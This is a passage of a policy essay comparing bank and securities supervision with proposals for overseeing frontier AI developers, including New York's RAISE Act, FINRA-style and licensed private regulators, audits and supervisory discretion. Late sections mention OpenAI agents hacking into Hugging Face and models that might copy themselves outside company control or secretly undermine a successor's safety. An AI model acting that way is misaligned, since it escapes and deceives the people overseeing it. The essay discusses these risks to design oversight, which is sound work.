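| Routine examination | A full examination every 12 to 18 months | DFS can review a firm's cybersecurity when it examines the firm | None |
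| Supervisory findings | Written findings that management must address | DFS can raise cybersecurity problems in its examination reports | None |
| Officer certification | Only for particular filings, such as quarterly financial reports | Every year | None |
| Levy | Banks pay for the OCC | Financial firms pay for DFS | Large developers pay for DIGIT |
| Incident report | Within 36 hours for serious computer incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
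| Sanctions | Agreements, public orders, fines, removal of officers, receivership | Consent orders and fines | Lawsuits by the attorney general for up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day from DIGIT for registration failures |

Bores's comparison with Part 500 therefore fits only part of the final law. Like Part 500, the act requires a documented program and incident reports, but it omits the yearly certification, and DFS has no routine examinations to check whether the program works.

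As enacted, the RAISE Act requires developers to keep the information they redact, but it doesn't entitle DIGIT to read it. Every large developer must also name someone to receive DIGIT's questions, but the act contains no express duty to answer them. Some published summaries suggest broader duties. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists a duty to keep records for DFS to examine, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit obligations.

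### Could DFS add examinations or certifications?

DIGIT might be able to fill some of these gaps by regulation. Section 1429 (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) lets it adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as information about the aftermath of an incident.

A yearly certification would probably fit within this power. Large developers already have to follow their safety frameworks, and a signed statement that they did so is a kind of report. DIGIT also decides the form and contents of the disclosure statement, so it might be able to require a senior officer to sign it, though ordinarily only every two years. A company could still object that the legislature listed the statement's contents and did not include a certification.

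An examination would be much harder to justify. Interviewing employees, inspecting systems and repeating tests go well beyond reporting, and no provision of the act calls for them. New York's courts have rejected regulations that made policy without the legislature's authority. In 2014, the state's highest court ruled against New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had no power to adopt it. A developer challenging an examination rule could also point out that lawmakers had removed the independent audit from the act.

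DFS's older powers are of limited use for overseeing AI developers. It examines banks under the state's Banking Law and insurers under its Insurance Law, and registering with DIGIT does not make an AI developer a bank or an insurer. The Financial Services Law, which established DFS, also lets it make rules and investigate, but these powers mostly concern financial products and services. DFS might argue that its investigative powers extend to every law it administers. Even if a court agreed, investigating a suspected violation is different from examining a company that has done nothing wrong. The attorney general faces a similar limit, since she can subpoena a business's documents only when investigating possible illegality.

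It would be safer for DIGIT to ask for better documents. For example, a rule could require developers to submit their full internal-use assessments instead of summaries, along with the test results behind them. DIGIT's staff could then look for gaps and contradictions without visiting developers, but they would still depend on developers to supply complete records.

### The argument for starting with disclosure

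*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In the RAISE Act, the legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. Requiring the same documents from all of them makes it easier to compare companies and harder for one to abandon its commitments quietly.

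This approach also requires less of the regulator. DIGIT can ask each company to explain how it tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, even if DIGIT doesn't yet know the best way to test for this. If the reports show that one method finds dangers that others miss, DIGIT can recommend that the legislature require it. Schuett and colleagues propose a similar path from principles to rules, but theirs also relies on regulators and outside parties watching companies closely.

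Disclosure is a weaker answer to the race that worried Bores, because the act sets a minimum standard for disclosure but lets each company set its own standard for testing. A company can lawfully cut its safety testing from six months to three if it rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days. Customers and rivals will see the change, which may embarrass the company.

Supporters of government examiners also object that an office that only receives reports cannot check them. The developer in the earlier example tested its unreleased model in February and then trained it further. In June, it could send DIGIT an accurate summary of the February assessment, which found little risk. DIGIT might not learn about the extra training or the backlog of unreviewed warnings. If the company's framework promised new tests after further training, the attorney general could sue, but only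 after someone discovered that the company had skipped them.

In September, New York Attorney General Letitia James's office urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report on Fingerlakes1.com. This gives the state a source of information that the company does not control. But an employee has to recognize the problem and be willing to report it, whereas an examiner could ask to see the latest tests.

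New York is also setting up a center that could independently test some companies' claims. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test frontier systems and train safety experts. Governor Hochul first announced it in January, with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. Its researchers could compare a released model's behavior with its transparency report, but the RAISE Act does not require companies to give them access to unreleased models.

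Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the act, possibly including a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous system. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a more extensive proposal, a second version of the law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop their models and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. These changes would directly address the objection about unchecked reports. The proposal could also limit the computing power that AI companies use.

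## The case for an industry-funded or private supervisor

New York's proposed second AI law would have state-licensed private auditors check on developers. Other proposals would have private organizations do most of the supervision. AI companies would pay for it, and in most versions a public agency would oversee the private supervisors.

Supporters point out that testing frontier models takes scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, which the companies can afford. They also expect a private body to change its methods faster than a government agency can. Some also want a supervisor that is insulated from politics. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court decision in June, and that a new AI agency would too.

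### How FINRA supervises brokers

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American securities brokerages. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business. Members fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, their trading and the number of people they register to sell securities.

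FINRA writes rules of conduct and examines each member firm every one to four years, depending on how risky the firm looks. It also makes extra visits after complaints or tips. The examinations work much like bank examinations, but serious cases go to FINRA's enforcement lawyers. The firm can settle or defend itself before a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individuals from the business.

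A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules and inspects FINRA.

In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without prior government review. If Congress let a private AI body block a model's release on its own authority, developers could raise the same objection.

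### The plan for an AI version

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. The industry would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

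Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The AI companies wanted predictability. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the demands were excessive. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. But the administration had not decided what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what role the SEC would play.

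The plan then stalled. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration in August but did not win enough support, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 14, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Boak (2026) in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

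The next day, OpenAI said it was working with other large AI companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

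Industry would fund this version, as it funds FINRA, but without the public control that FINRA is under. No law would require developers to join, and no agency would approve the rules or hear appeals. The companies have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path toward self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways. The commitment is voluntary, so it does not bind developers that decline to sign.

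### Ball's licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private regulators. Each regulator would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Participation would be voluntary, but the framework would give developers a reason to join.

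In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims, which are lawsuits for injury or loss, when other people misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this to phone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the phone company. Without such a system, Ball expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first real AI safety standards through individual lawsuits. Legislators who found full immunity too generous could limit it to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

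Developers would choose their own regulator, so they might all choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a regulator that ignored violations. All the developers that regulator had certified would then lose their immunity, even those that had behaved well, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax regulator with careless clients.

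The threat of revoking a regulator's license may be less credible in an industry with roughly five frontier developers. If three of them used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. If each developer used a different regulator, each regulator would depend on a single client for its income.

Ball would not extend the immunity to cases where a developer's own models escape and harm somebody, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face. Developers could therefore still be sued where they have the most control, but certification would be worth less to a company whose biggest risks come from models it has not released.

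### A contract with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a contract, which needs no new law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that the evaluators could not stop anything.

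Under their contract, developers would each admit an independent team that could stop them from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The developers would all pay into a fund that the outside body controlled, so no company would pay its own supervisors directly. The power to stop training or a release would take effect only when an agreed number of developers had signed, because a company that accepted it alone could fall behind its rivals.

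The proposal has a precedent in the New York Clearing House. The city's banks founded it in 1853, when the United States had no central bank, to settle the checks they held against one another. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it examined member banks when rumors spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank outside the clearing house had no easy way to settle its customers' checks. Members also had a financial interest in one another's health, because during panics they issued joint certificates to use in place of cash and shared the losses if a borrowing bank could not repay.

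The clearing house had much less control over firms that could do without it. Trust companies, which competed with banks under looser rules, used its services through member banks. In 1903 it told them to hold more cash in reserve, and most of them left instead. Four years later, depositors ran on the trust companies, and one of the largest, the Knickerbocker, suspended payments. The panic of 1907 helped persuade Congress to create the Federal Reserve.

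Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI developers to be tempted in the same way. A company ordered to stop work it had spent years on could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. The researchers would therefore ask investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers. They regard the contract as a way to build expertise until legislators pass a law.

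Cloud providers could apply the most pressure, since training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of chips. But Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop AI models, so they would be enforcing the contract against their competitors and, less reliably, against themselves. AI developers also have less reason to police each other than the New York banks had, because they do not share one another's losses.

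### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits by private auditors from 2028. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Some of an AI auditor's checks are simple. If a company promises in its safety framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can ask for the dated results. It is much harder to judge whether the test was good enough to find the danger, or whether the company's filters would stop a determined user. Financial auditors face comparable questions, such as whether a bank has set aside enough money for bad loans, but they have detailed accounting standards.

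Gadinis argues that AI auditors need a similar written standard and that nobody has yet supplied one. An auditor who could only check a company against its own framework might truthfully report that the company had complied, even if the framework was weak.

### When the overseer depends on the companies

The most serious objection to all these designs is that the overseer gets its money, its information and often its staff from the companies it oversees. Public supervisors can also grow too close to an industry, but a private one may lose income if it is strict.

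The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and agencies gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang et al., 2012) compared the two and found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too in 1974, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those that brought in larger fees.

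An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing how auditors are paid can help. Factories there had to have their pollution audited by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was actually above.

The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. It does support the pooled payments in *Who Can Say No?*, and a state that requires AI audits could also assign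 the auditors itself.

FINRA already avoids the worst version of this conflict, because a brokerage cannot choose a more lenient regulator or withhold its levy. It has still missed enormous frauds. Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme paid earlier investors with later investors' money until it collapsed in 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage for years. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board concluded that examiners had come across facts that deserved further inquiry but had not pursued them.

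The committee also reviewed the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua as part of a $7 billion fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned that the certificates might be fraudulent.

Closeness to the industry could have played a part. Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock market when FINRA's predecessor owned it. But FINRA also had limited authority. It did not oversee investment advisers, and Madoff's fraud was in his advisory business. Its staff also doubted that Stanford's certificates were securities, and if they were not, FINRA had no authority over them.

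The SEC, a public agency with broader powers, did little better. It examined Madoff's firm several times without uncovering the fraud, and its examiners suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme as early as 1997. These cases are stronger evidence against narrow authority and poor follow-up than against industry funding. An AI body that could only test models before release would have similarly narrow authority.

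Defenders of private oversight have proposed several ways to make it more independent. Ball suggests requiring the regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, although the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

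The same article proposes separating the money by purpose. Only funds from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. But even a well-funded evaluator needs access to the models, which companies now grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organizations could help oversee AI, but only alongside public regulation. The history of accounting, which Gadinis offers as a model for private standards, supports Steele's view. Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for about 25 years. In 2001 it became an independent board, whose full-time members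 gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The accountants made this change after the SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules without it. No agency currently has that kind of leverage over the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

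## The case that bank supervision is the wrong model

Most of these proposals, public and private, treat finance as evidence that close oversight of a complicated industry can work. Some critics doubt that supervision works well enough even for banks. Others point out that AI developers lack the ties to the state that make banks listen to their supervisors. Banks, and recently their regulators, complain that supervisors have had too much discretion.

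### Supervision may not work well enough even for banks

Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, believes banks need supervisors, but in July 2026 he argued that the way agencies organize supervision makes periodic failure likely.

The argument starts with the fact that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. When Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed in 2023, nearly everyone blamed the supervisors, but the banks had mostly complied with the capital rules, and it is hard to say what more the supervisors owed the public. Perfectly safe banks would hold only government bonds and make no loans, so the country has to accept some failures. In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, supervisors in effect decided how many failures to accept through their judgments about individual banks. Capital and liquidity rules now determine that trade-off,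 and neither Congress nor the agencies have explained what supervision should add. Without that explanation, people can blame supervisors for almost any failure but can't tell beforehand whether supervisors are doing enough.

Even an agency's leaders often can't tell how well its examiners do their work. An agency head who reads that a bank's risk model is sound doesn't know whether the examiner tested it well or missed a flaw. A bank will complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress if an examiner is too harsh, but probably nobody will complain if she overlooks something, and the losses may not appear for years. Neighbors of a polluted river notice much sooner when environmental inspectors are lax. Tarullo adds that examiners who disagreed with an instruction have occasionally diluted or ignored it while reporting that they had carried it out.

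Agency leaders try to compensate by giving examiners a list of priorities, but Tarullo argues that this leaves examiners with little reason to look into anything else. Suppose an examiner with a dozen priorities notices something odd that isn't among them and would take weeks to investigate. If her superiors dismiss the concern, she loses standing with them, and the bank may learn that it can ignore her. If she is right, the danger may not become apparent until long after she has changed jobs. Examiners have told Tarullo that a bank's failure seems unlikely in any given case, while neglecting their leaders' priorities has immediate consequences, so they keep to the list.

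A list of supervisory priorities can discourage the independent judgment that supervision is meant to provide. It can also lead to pointless criticism, because an examiner may write up a trivial weakness in a priority area to show that she is paying attention. A bank can face too many demands about small problems while its examiners miss a large one.

This can happen under strict leaders, who keep adding priorities. Lenient leaders can fail differently, by quietly telling staff to ease off, which weakens the rules without the public process needed to change them. The shortcomings at the three banks lasted through administrations of both parties.

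Politics makes matters worse, since few people want less lending while the economy is growing. In January 2006 the bank agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending. At a hearing that September, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Tarullo gives less weight to the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired. He cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, which found that banks hire examiners mainly for their expertise when enforcement becomes tougher. If that is right, a ban on moving straight from the agency to a bank would leave most of the problem unsolved.

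Tarullo argues that abolishing supervision would be worse than keeping it. He considers supervision "usually fairly effective". To get the same safety from rules alone, regulators would have to raise capital requirements considerably, and banks would lend less or the lending would move to firms outside the rules. Relying on rules alone looks even weaker in AI, because no measure of a model's danger is as well established as a bank's capital ratio. But the missing standard would also be a bigger problem for AI supervision, because without an equivalent of the capital rules, examiners would be in roughly the position of bank examiners in the 1960s, deciding for themselves how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster progress.

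The small number of developers would help with the other problems. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up a system of committees for the eight most important American banks. The committees bring examiners together with economists and market specialists, and let them raise doubts informally before they stake their reputations on them. Tarullo doubts that the agencies have the resources to do this for thousands of banks, but an AI agency would oversee only a handful of companies. But some participants told him that the system had begun to grow rigid.

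His most ambitious suggestion is to have an AI model search the agencies' data for weaknesses. Examiners would investigate each warning, and they and their superiors would record their decisions. The model has no career to protect, so it would not hold back a warning to avoid annoying anyone. This arrangement would be awkward for an agency that oversees AI developers, because the best model for the job might come from a company it was examining.

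### AI developers are not banks

Even if these repairs worked, a second group of critics would still object that bank supervision depends on a bargain that AI companies have never made. The government insures a bank's deposits and lends to the bank in an emergency, so it has a financial reason to inspect. It also controls things the bank cannot do without, which gives the bank a reason to act on a critical letter from an examiner, whereas an AI developer might ignore the same letter.

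| What the government provides or controls | Reason to supervise a bank | Leverage over a bank | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Insured depositors have little reason to watch the bank, and the insurance fund bears losses | Losing insurance would soon close the bank | None |
| Emergency loans | Banks may take more risk if they expect help | The Federal Reserve can refuse to lend | None |
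| Charter | Little by itself | A national bank cannot operate without one | A license to train frontier models, which would need a new law |
| Approval of mergers and branches | Little by itself | Delay can ruin a deal | Approval before each release, as in the MONITOR Act |
| Power to wind up a failed bank | The government has to manage the failure | Owners and managers lose control | An order to halt a model or a training run |

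Deposit insurance is a less important reason for bank supervision than this objection suggests. The OCC began supervising national banks in 1863, about 70 years before federal deposit insurance, and some states had begun supervising banks in the early 1800s. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the New York clearing house also examined its members without needing a government guarantee. Early national banks issued notes that the public used as money, so a bank's failure could hurt people who had never chosen to invest in it.

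That older reason applies at least as strongly to AI. Someone harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize how quickly risky products change, which also has nothing to do with deposits.

The lack of leverage is a more serious problem, and history supports the critics here, because bank examiners' influence has always depended on the powers behind them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests revocable licenses, which are common in finance, along with inspections and publicly naming companies that break the rules.

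Requiring approval before release could also give a supervisor leverage over smaller matters. A developer racing a rival to market might then answer its examiners promptly, as a bank does when it needs approval for a merger. But Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that a licensing system modeled on drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers applied it simplistically.

The federal government already has some powers it could use. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* singles out the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and the export control rules as particularly promising. It also concludes that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June were powerful but blunt, like the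 early OCC's power to close a bank, and a supervisor needs measures that are stronger than a letter but less drastic than a shutdown.

#### When a failure cannot be undone

The difference between banks and AI developers that would be hardest to legislate away is what happens when supervision fails. When a bank fails, the government can replace depositors' money. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008 without costing the deposit insurance fund anything, because JPMorgan bought it cheaply and took over its deposits. In 2023 the government stopped that year's bank panic by guaranteeing the uninsured deposits at the failed banks and lending to other banks on generous terms. Rescues can still be very expensive. The Treasury put more than $200 billion into banks in 2008 and 2009, and Tarullo cites considerable evidence that financial crises leave economies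 permanently smaller than they would have been.

Bank supervisors have remedies when a bank fails, but an AI supervisor would have no comparable remedy for some of the harms people fear from AI. If thieves copied a model's weights, officials could not recall the copies, even if they took over the company the next morning. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes two other dangers, which are that a model in internal use might copy itself outside the company's control or secretly undermine the safety of a more powerful successor. If the model then helped to cause mass deaths, compensation would not undo them.

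Bank supervisors can also learn from their failures. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, currently $50 million, the law requires the agency's inspector general to investigate. An AI supervisor might not get a second chance after the worst kind of failure, so it would have to learn from near misses like July's Hugging Face hack. New York's law would not require developers to report some of these near misses.

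This makes "usually fairly effective" a worrying standard for AI. That isn't a reason for less oversight, because fines and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. It suggests that a supervisor of AI developers would need the power to stop dangerous work early, and that the public should not have to rely on the supervisor alone. When a bank examiner misses a bad loan, the bank's capital can absorb the loss. Developers would need their own protections against an examiner's mistakes, such as well-isolated test environments and a fast way to shut a model down. Many AI harms, including most fraud, are closer to a bank loss than to a catastrophe, and ordinary supervision may be good enough for them.

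### Discretion can burden companies and strain the rule of law

If officials have the power to stop work early, how they would use it matters more. Banks have long complained that examiners privately demand things that no rule requires. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it imposes a new duty on every bank. But an examiner can achieve much the same result without publishing anything, by pressing one bank after another to adopt the same practice.

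Since 2025 the federal bank agencies have largely accepted this criticism. That June, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that a focus on material financial risk would reduce the attention examiners gave to "processes" and "documentation". In October the OCC and FDIC proposed their narrower standard for findings. In November the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient.

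The agencies make a serious argument that time an examiner spends on a bank's paperwork is time she doesn't spend on its finances. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners concentrated on the process for managing liquidity while the bank's actual liquidity deteriorated. Examiners have also pushed banks toward a single "best practice" when a bank's own method may have worked equally well at lower cost. Tarullo concedes this, although he calls the material-risk limit "badly misguided". A bank can meet its capital requirement while bad lending practices make that capital inadequate, and an examiner who looks only at financial figures may notice too late.

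In remarks on banks' use of AI, quoted in PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*, Bowman also asked whether bankers were comfortable discussing emerging risks with their supervisors. Supervision might make an AI developer less candid too. If every doubt its safety team writes down could become a supervisory finding, the team has a reason to write down fewer.

In the earlier example, a supervisor asks a developer to have a second engineer approve every change that a model makes to its successor's code. The developer may have an automated check that catches more faults, but without a rule to point to, the developer would have to persuade the same official who made the request. Its competitors might have received a different request, and it would not know because supervision is confidential.

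#### The informal system that already exists

AI companies have already experienced some official discretion. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order setting out a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models were covered did not yet exist, and that the government might never publish them because they would be classified. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. In its policy blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

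According to *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic complied even though it was unclear whether the government had any legal power to insist. The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent. In his view, informal and arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor well-connected companies.

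Chilson's warning about discretion also supports the case for a supervision law. Officials frightened of a new model will probably intervene whether or not Congress has told them how. A statute could at least specify who may block a release, on what grounds, and how quickly a court must hear an appeal.

#### Wills's answers

Wills accepts that supervisors might act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or obstruct useful innovation. He defends discretion partly because it can be gentler than a rule. A supervisor who finds a small problem can offer advice, while a rule may treat a careless mistake and a dangerous one alike. He would also limit supervision to the developers of the most capable systems and to the most serious risks, and leave the rest to other regulators.

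It may be difficult to keep the supervisor's job narrow. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that lawmakers may add issues such as privacy and discrimination. It recommends ensuring that those issues have their own regulators, but acknowledges that this is "easier said than done". Governor Hochul already plans for DIGIT to cover social media and chatbots, though the office has not yet received its first quarterly summary from a frontier developer.

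Wills suggests guarding against bad judgment by moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, having outsiders review their work, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. Examiners could also study one topic at several companies at once, which would show whether they were treating similar companies alike. Wills proposes these measures mainly to keep supervisors from becoming too close to the industry, but several would also help prevent arbitrary demands. None gives a company the right to contest a demand, so a law would have to add that right.

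Courts may also limit an AI supervisor's discretion. Brookings' *As technology races forward* argues that after recent Supreme Court decisions, judges would probably not uphold federal agencies' authority to act on AI. Tarullo thinks existing law amply supports the discretion of bank supervisors, who can point to many statutes that mention or require supervision. But a new AI supervisor would have no such statutory history, so Congress would need to spell out its powers.

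Congress could also borrow the bank agencies' idea of a threshold but use a different test, since a test of financial harm would miss most of the dangers of AI. The law might allow a binding finding only when a weakness could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. The examiner in the earlier example could then require some effective check on the model's code but could only recommend the second engineer. The drawback is that examiners would have to let some sloppy practices pass, including a few that later turned out to be important.

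#### Different supervisors in different states

The White House objects to state AI laws partly because it considers them unpredictable. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their own borders. These objections apply only weakly to the RAISE Act and SB 53, which largely match each other and reserve their heavier duties for large companies.

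State supervision would revive the objection to a patchwork of state rules and make it stronger. New York and California can copy each other's statutes, but their examiners could read the same safety framework and demand different changes. Banking had a similar problem with its several federal agencies, and in 1978 Congress told them to establish uniform principles and standards for examinations. The states could agree on common standards for AI, or Congress could take over part of the supervision. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law in three areas while leaving states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. The objection to a patchwork is therefore also an argument for a single federal supervisor. That supervisor would have to work from published criteria to give companies the predictability the White House says they need.

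## Do examiners find and stop dangers that rules miss?

A supervisor for AI developers would be worth creating only if adding supervision to rules reduces risk more than rules alone. Bank examiners spend the most time at the banks that worry them, so closely supervised banks could look riskier than others even if supervision makes them safer. Economists have therefore looked for cases where similar banks under the same rules received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

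### Savings institutions that lost their supervisors

One such occasion came in September 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas. It was one of twelve regional banks that supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent them out mostly as home mortgages. Its district covered five states from Mississippi to New Mexico. The bank moved mainly for the better airport connections, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit rather than relocate. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts.

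Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in those states with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, which operated under the same rules. Before the move, risky property lending had followed similar trends in the two groups. Afterward, the thrifts that had lost their supervisors shifted an extra 3.5 to 5 percent of their assets, on average, into commercial property, construction and similar ventures, which Congress had only recently allowed. By the end of 1985, the gap exceeded 7 percent of assets. These thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than the others.

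These thrifts' reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percent of assets relative to other thrifts, but only because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets, at a time when the average thrift had less capital than that. An official who saw only their filings could have concluded that they were getting safer.

In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week sweep. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, even though they knew nothing about the individual thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision had raised the odds of failure by 30 percent, which implies about 24 additional failures and a $5.4 billion cost to the deposit insurance fund. These figures are rougher than the lending results because they are based on how often similar thrifts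 failed in other districts.

Falling oil prices don't seem to explain the extra risk, although much of the region depended on oil. The same pattern appears when Arkansas is compared with neighboring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil. Commercial banks in the region, which had other supervisors, did not take on the extra risk. The result is convincing for these thrifts, but their situation was extreme. They had almost no capital, had just gained the right to enter unfamiliar businesses, and went from ordinary supervision to almost none. Adding one more examiner at a bank that already has 15 might make little difference.

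Thrift oversight also split two jobs that bank examiners now combine. Examiners worked for Washington, checked the books against technical rules, and had no authority to ask for corrections. Supervisors worked for the regional banks, judged whether loans were sound, and pressed directors to act. After the move, the supervisors' office lost nearly all its staff, so almost no one was left to make thrifts change. The district also lost some of the people who could find problems, and examinations fell by 28 percent and became much shorter.

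### More attention and stricter examiners

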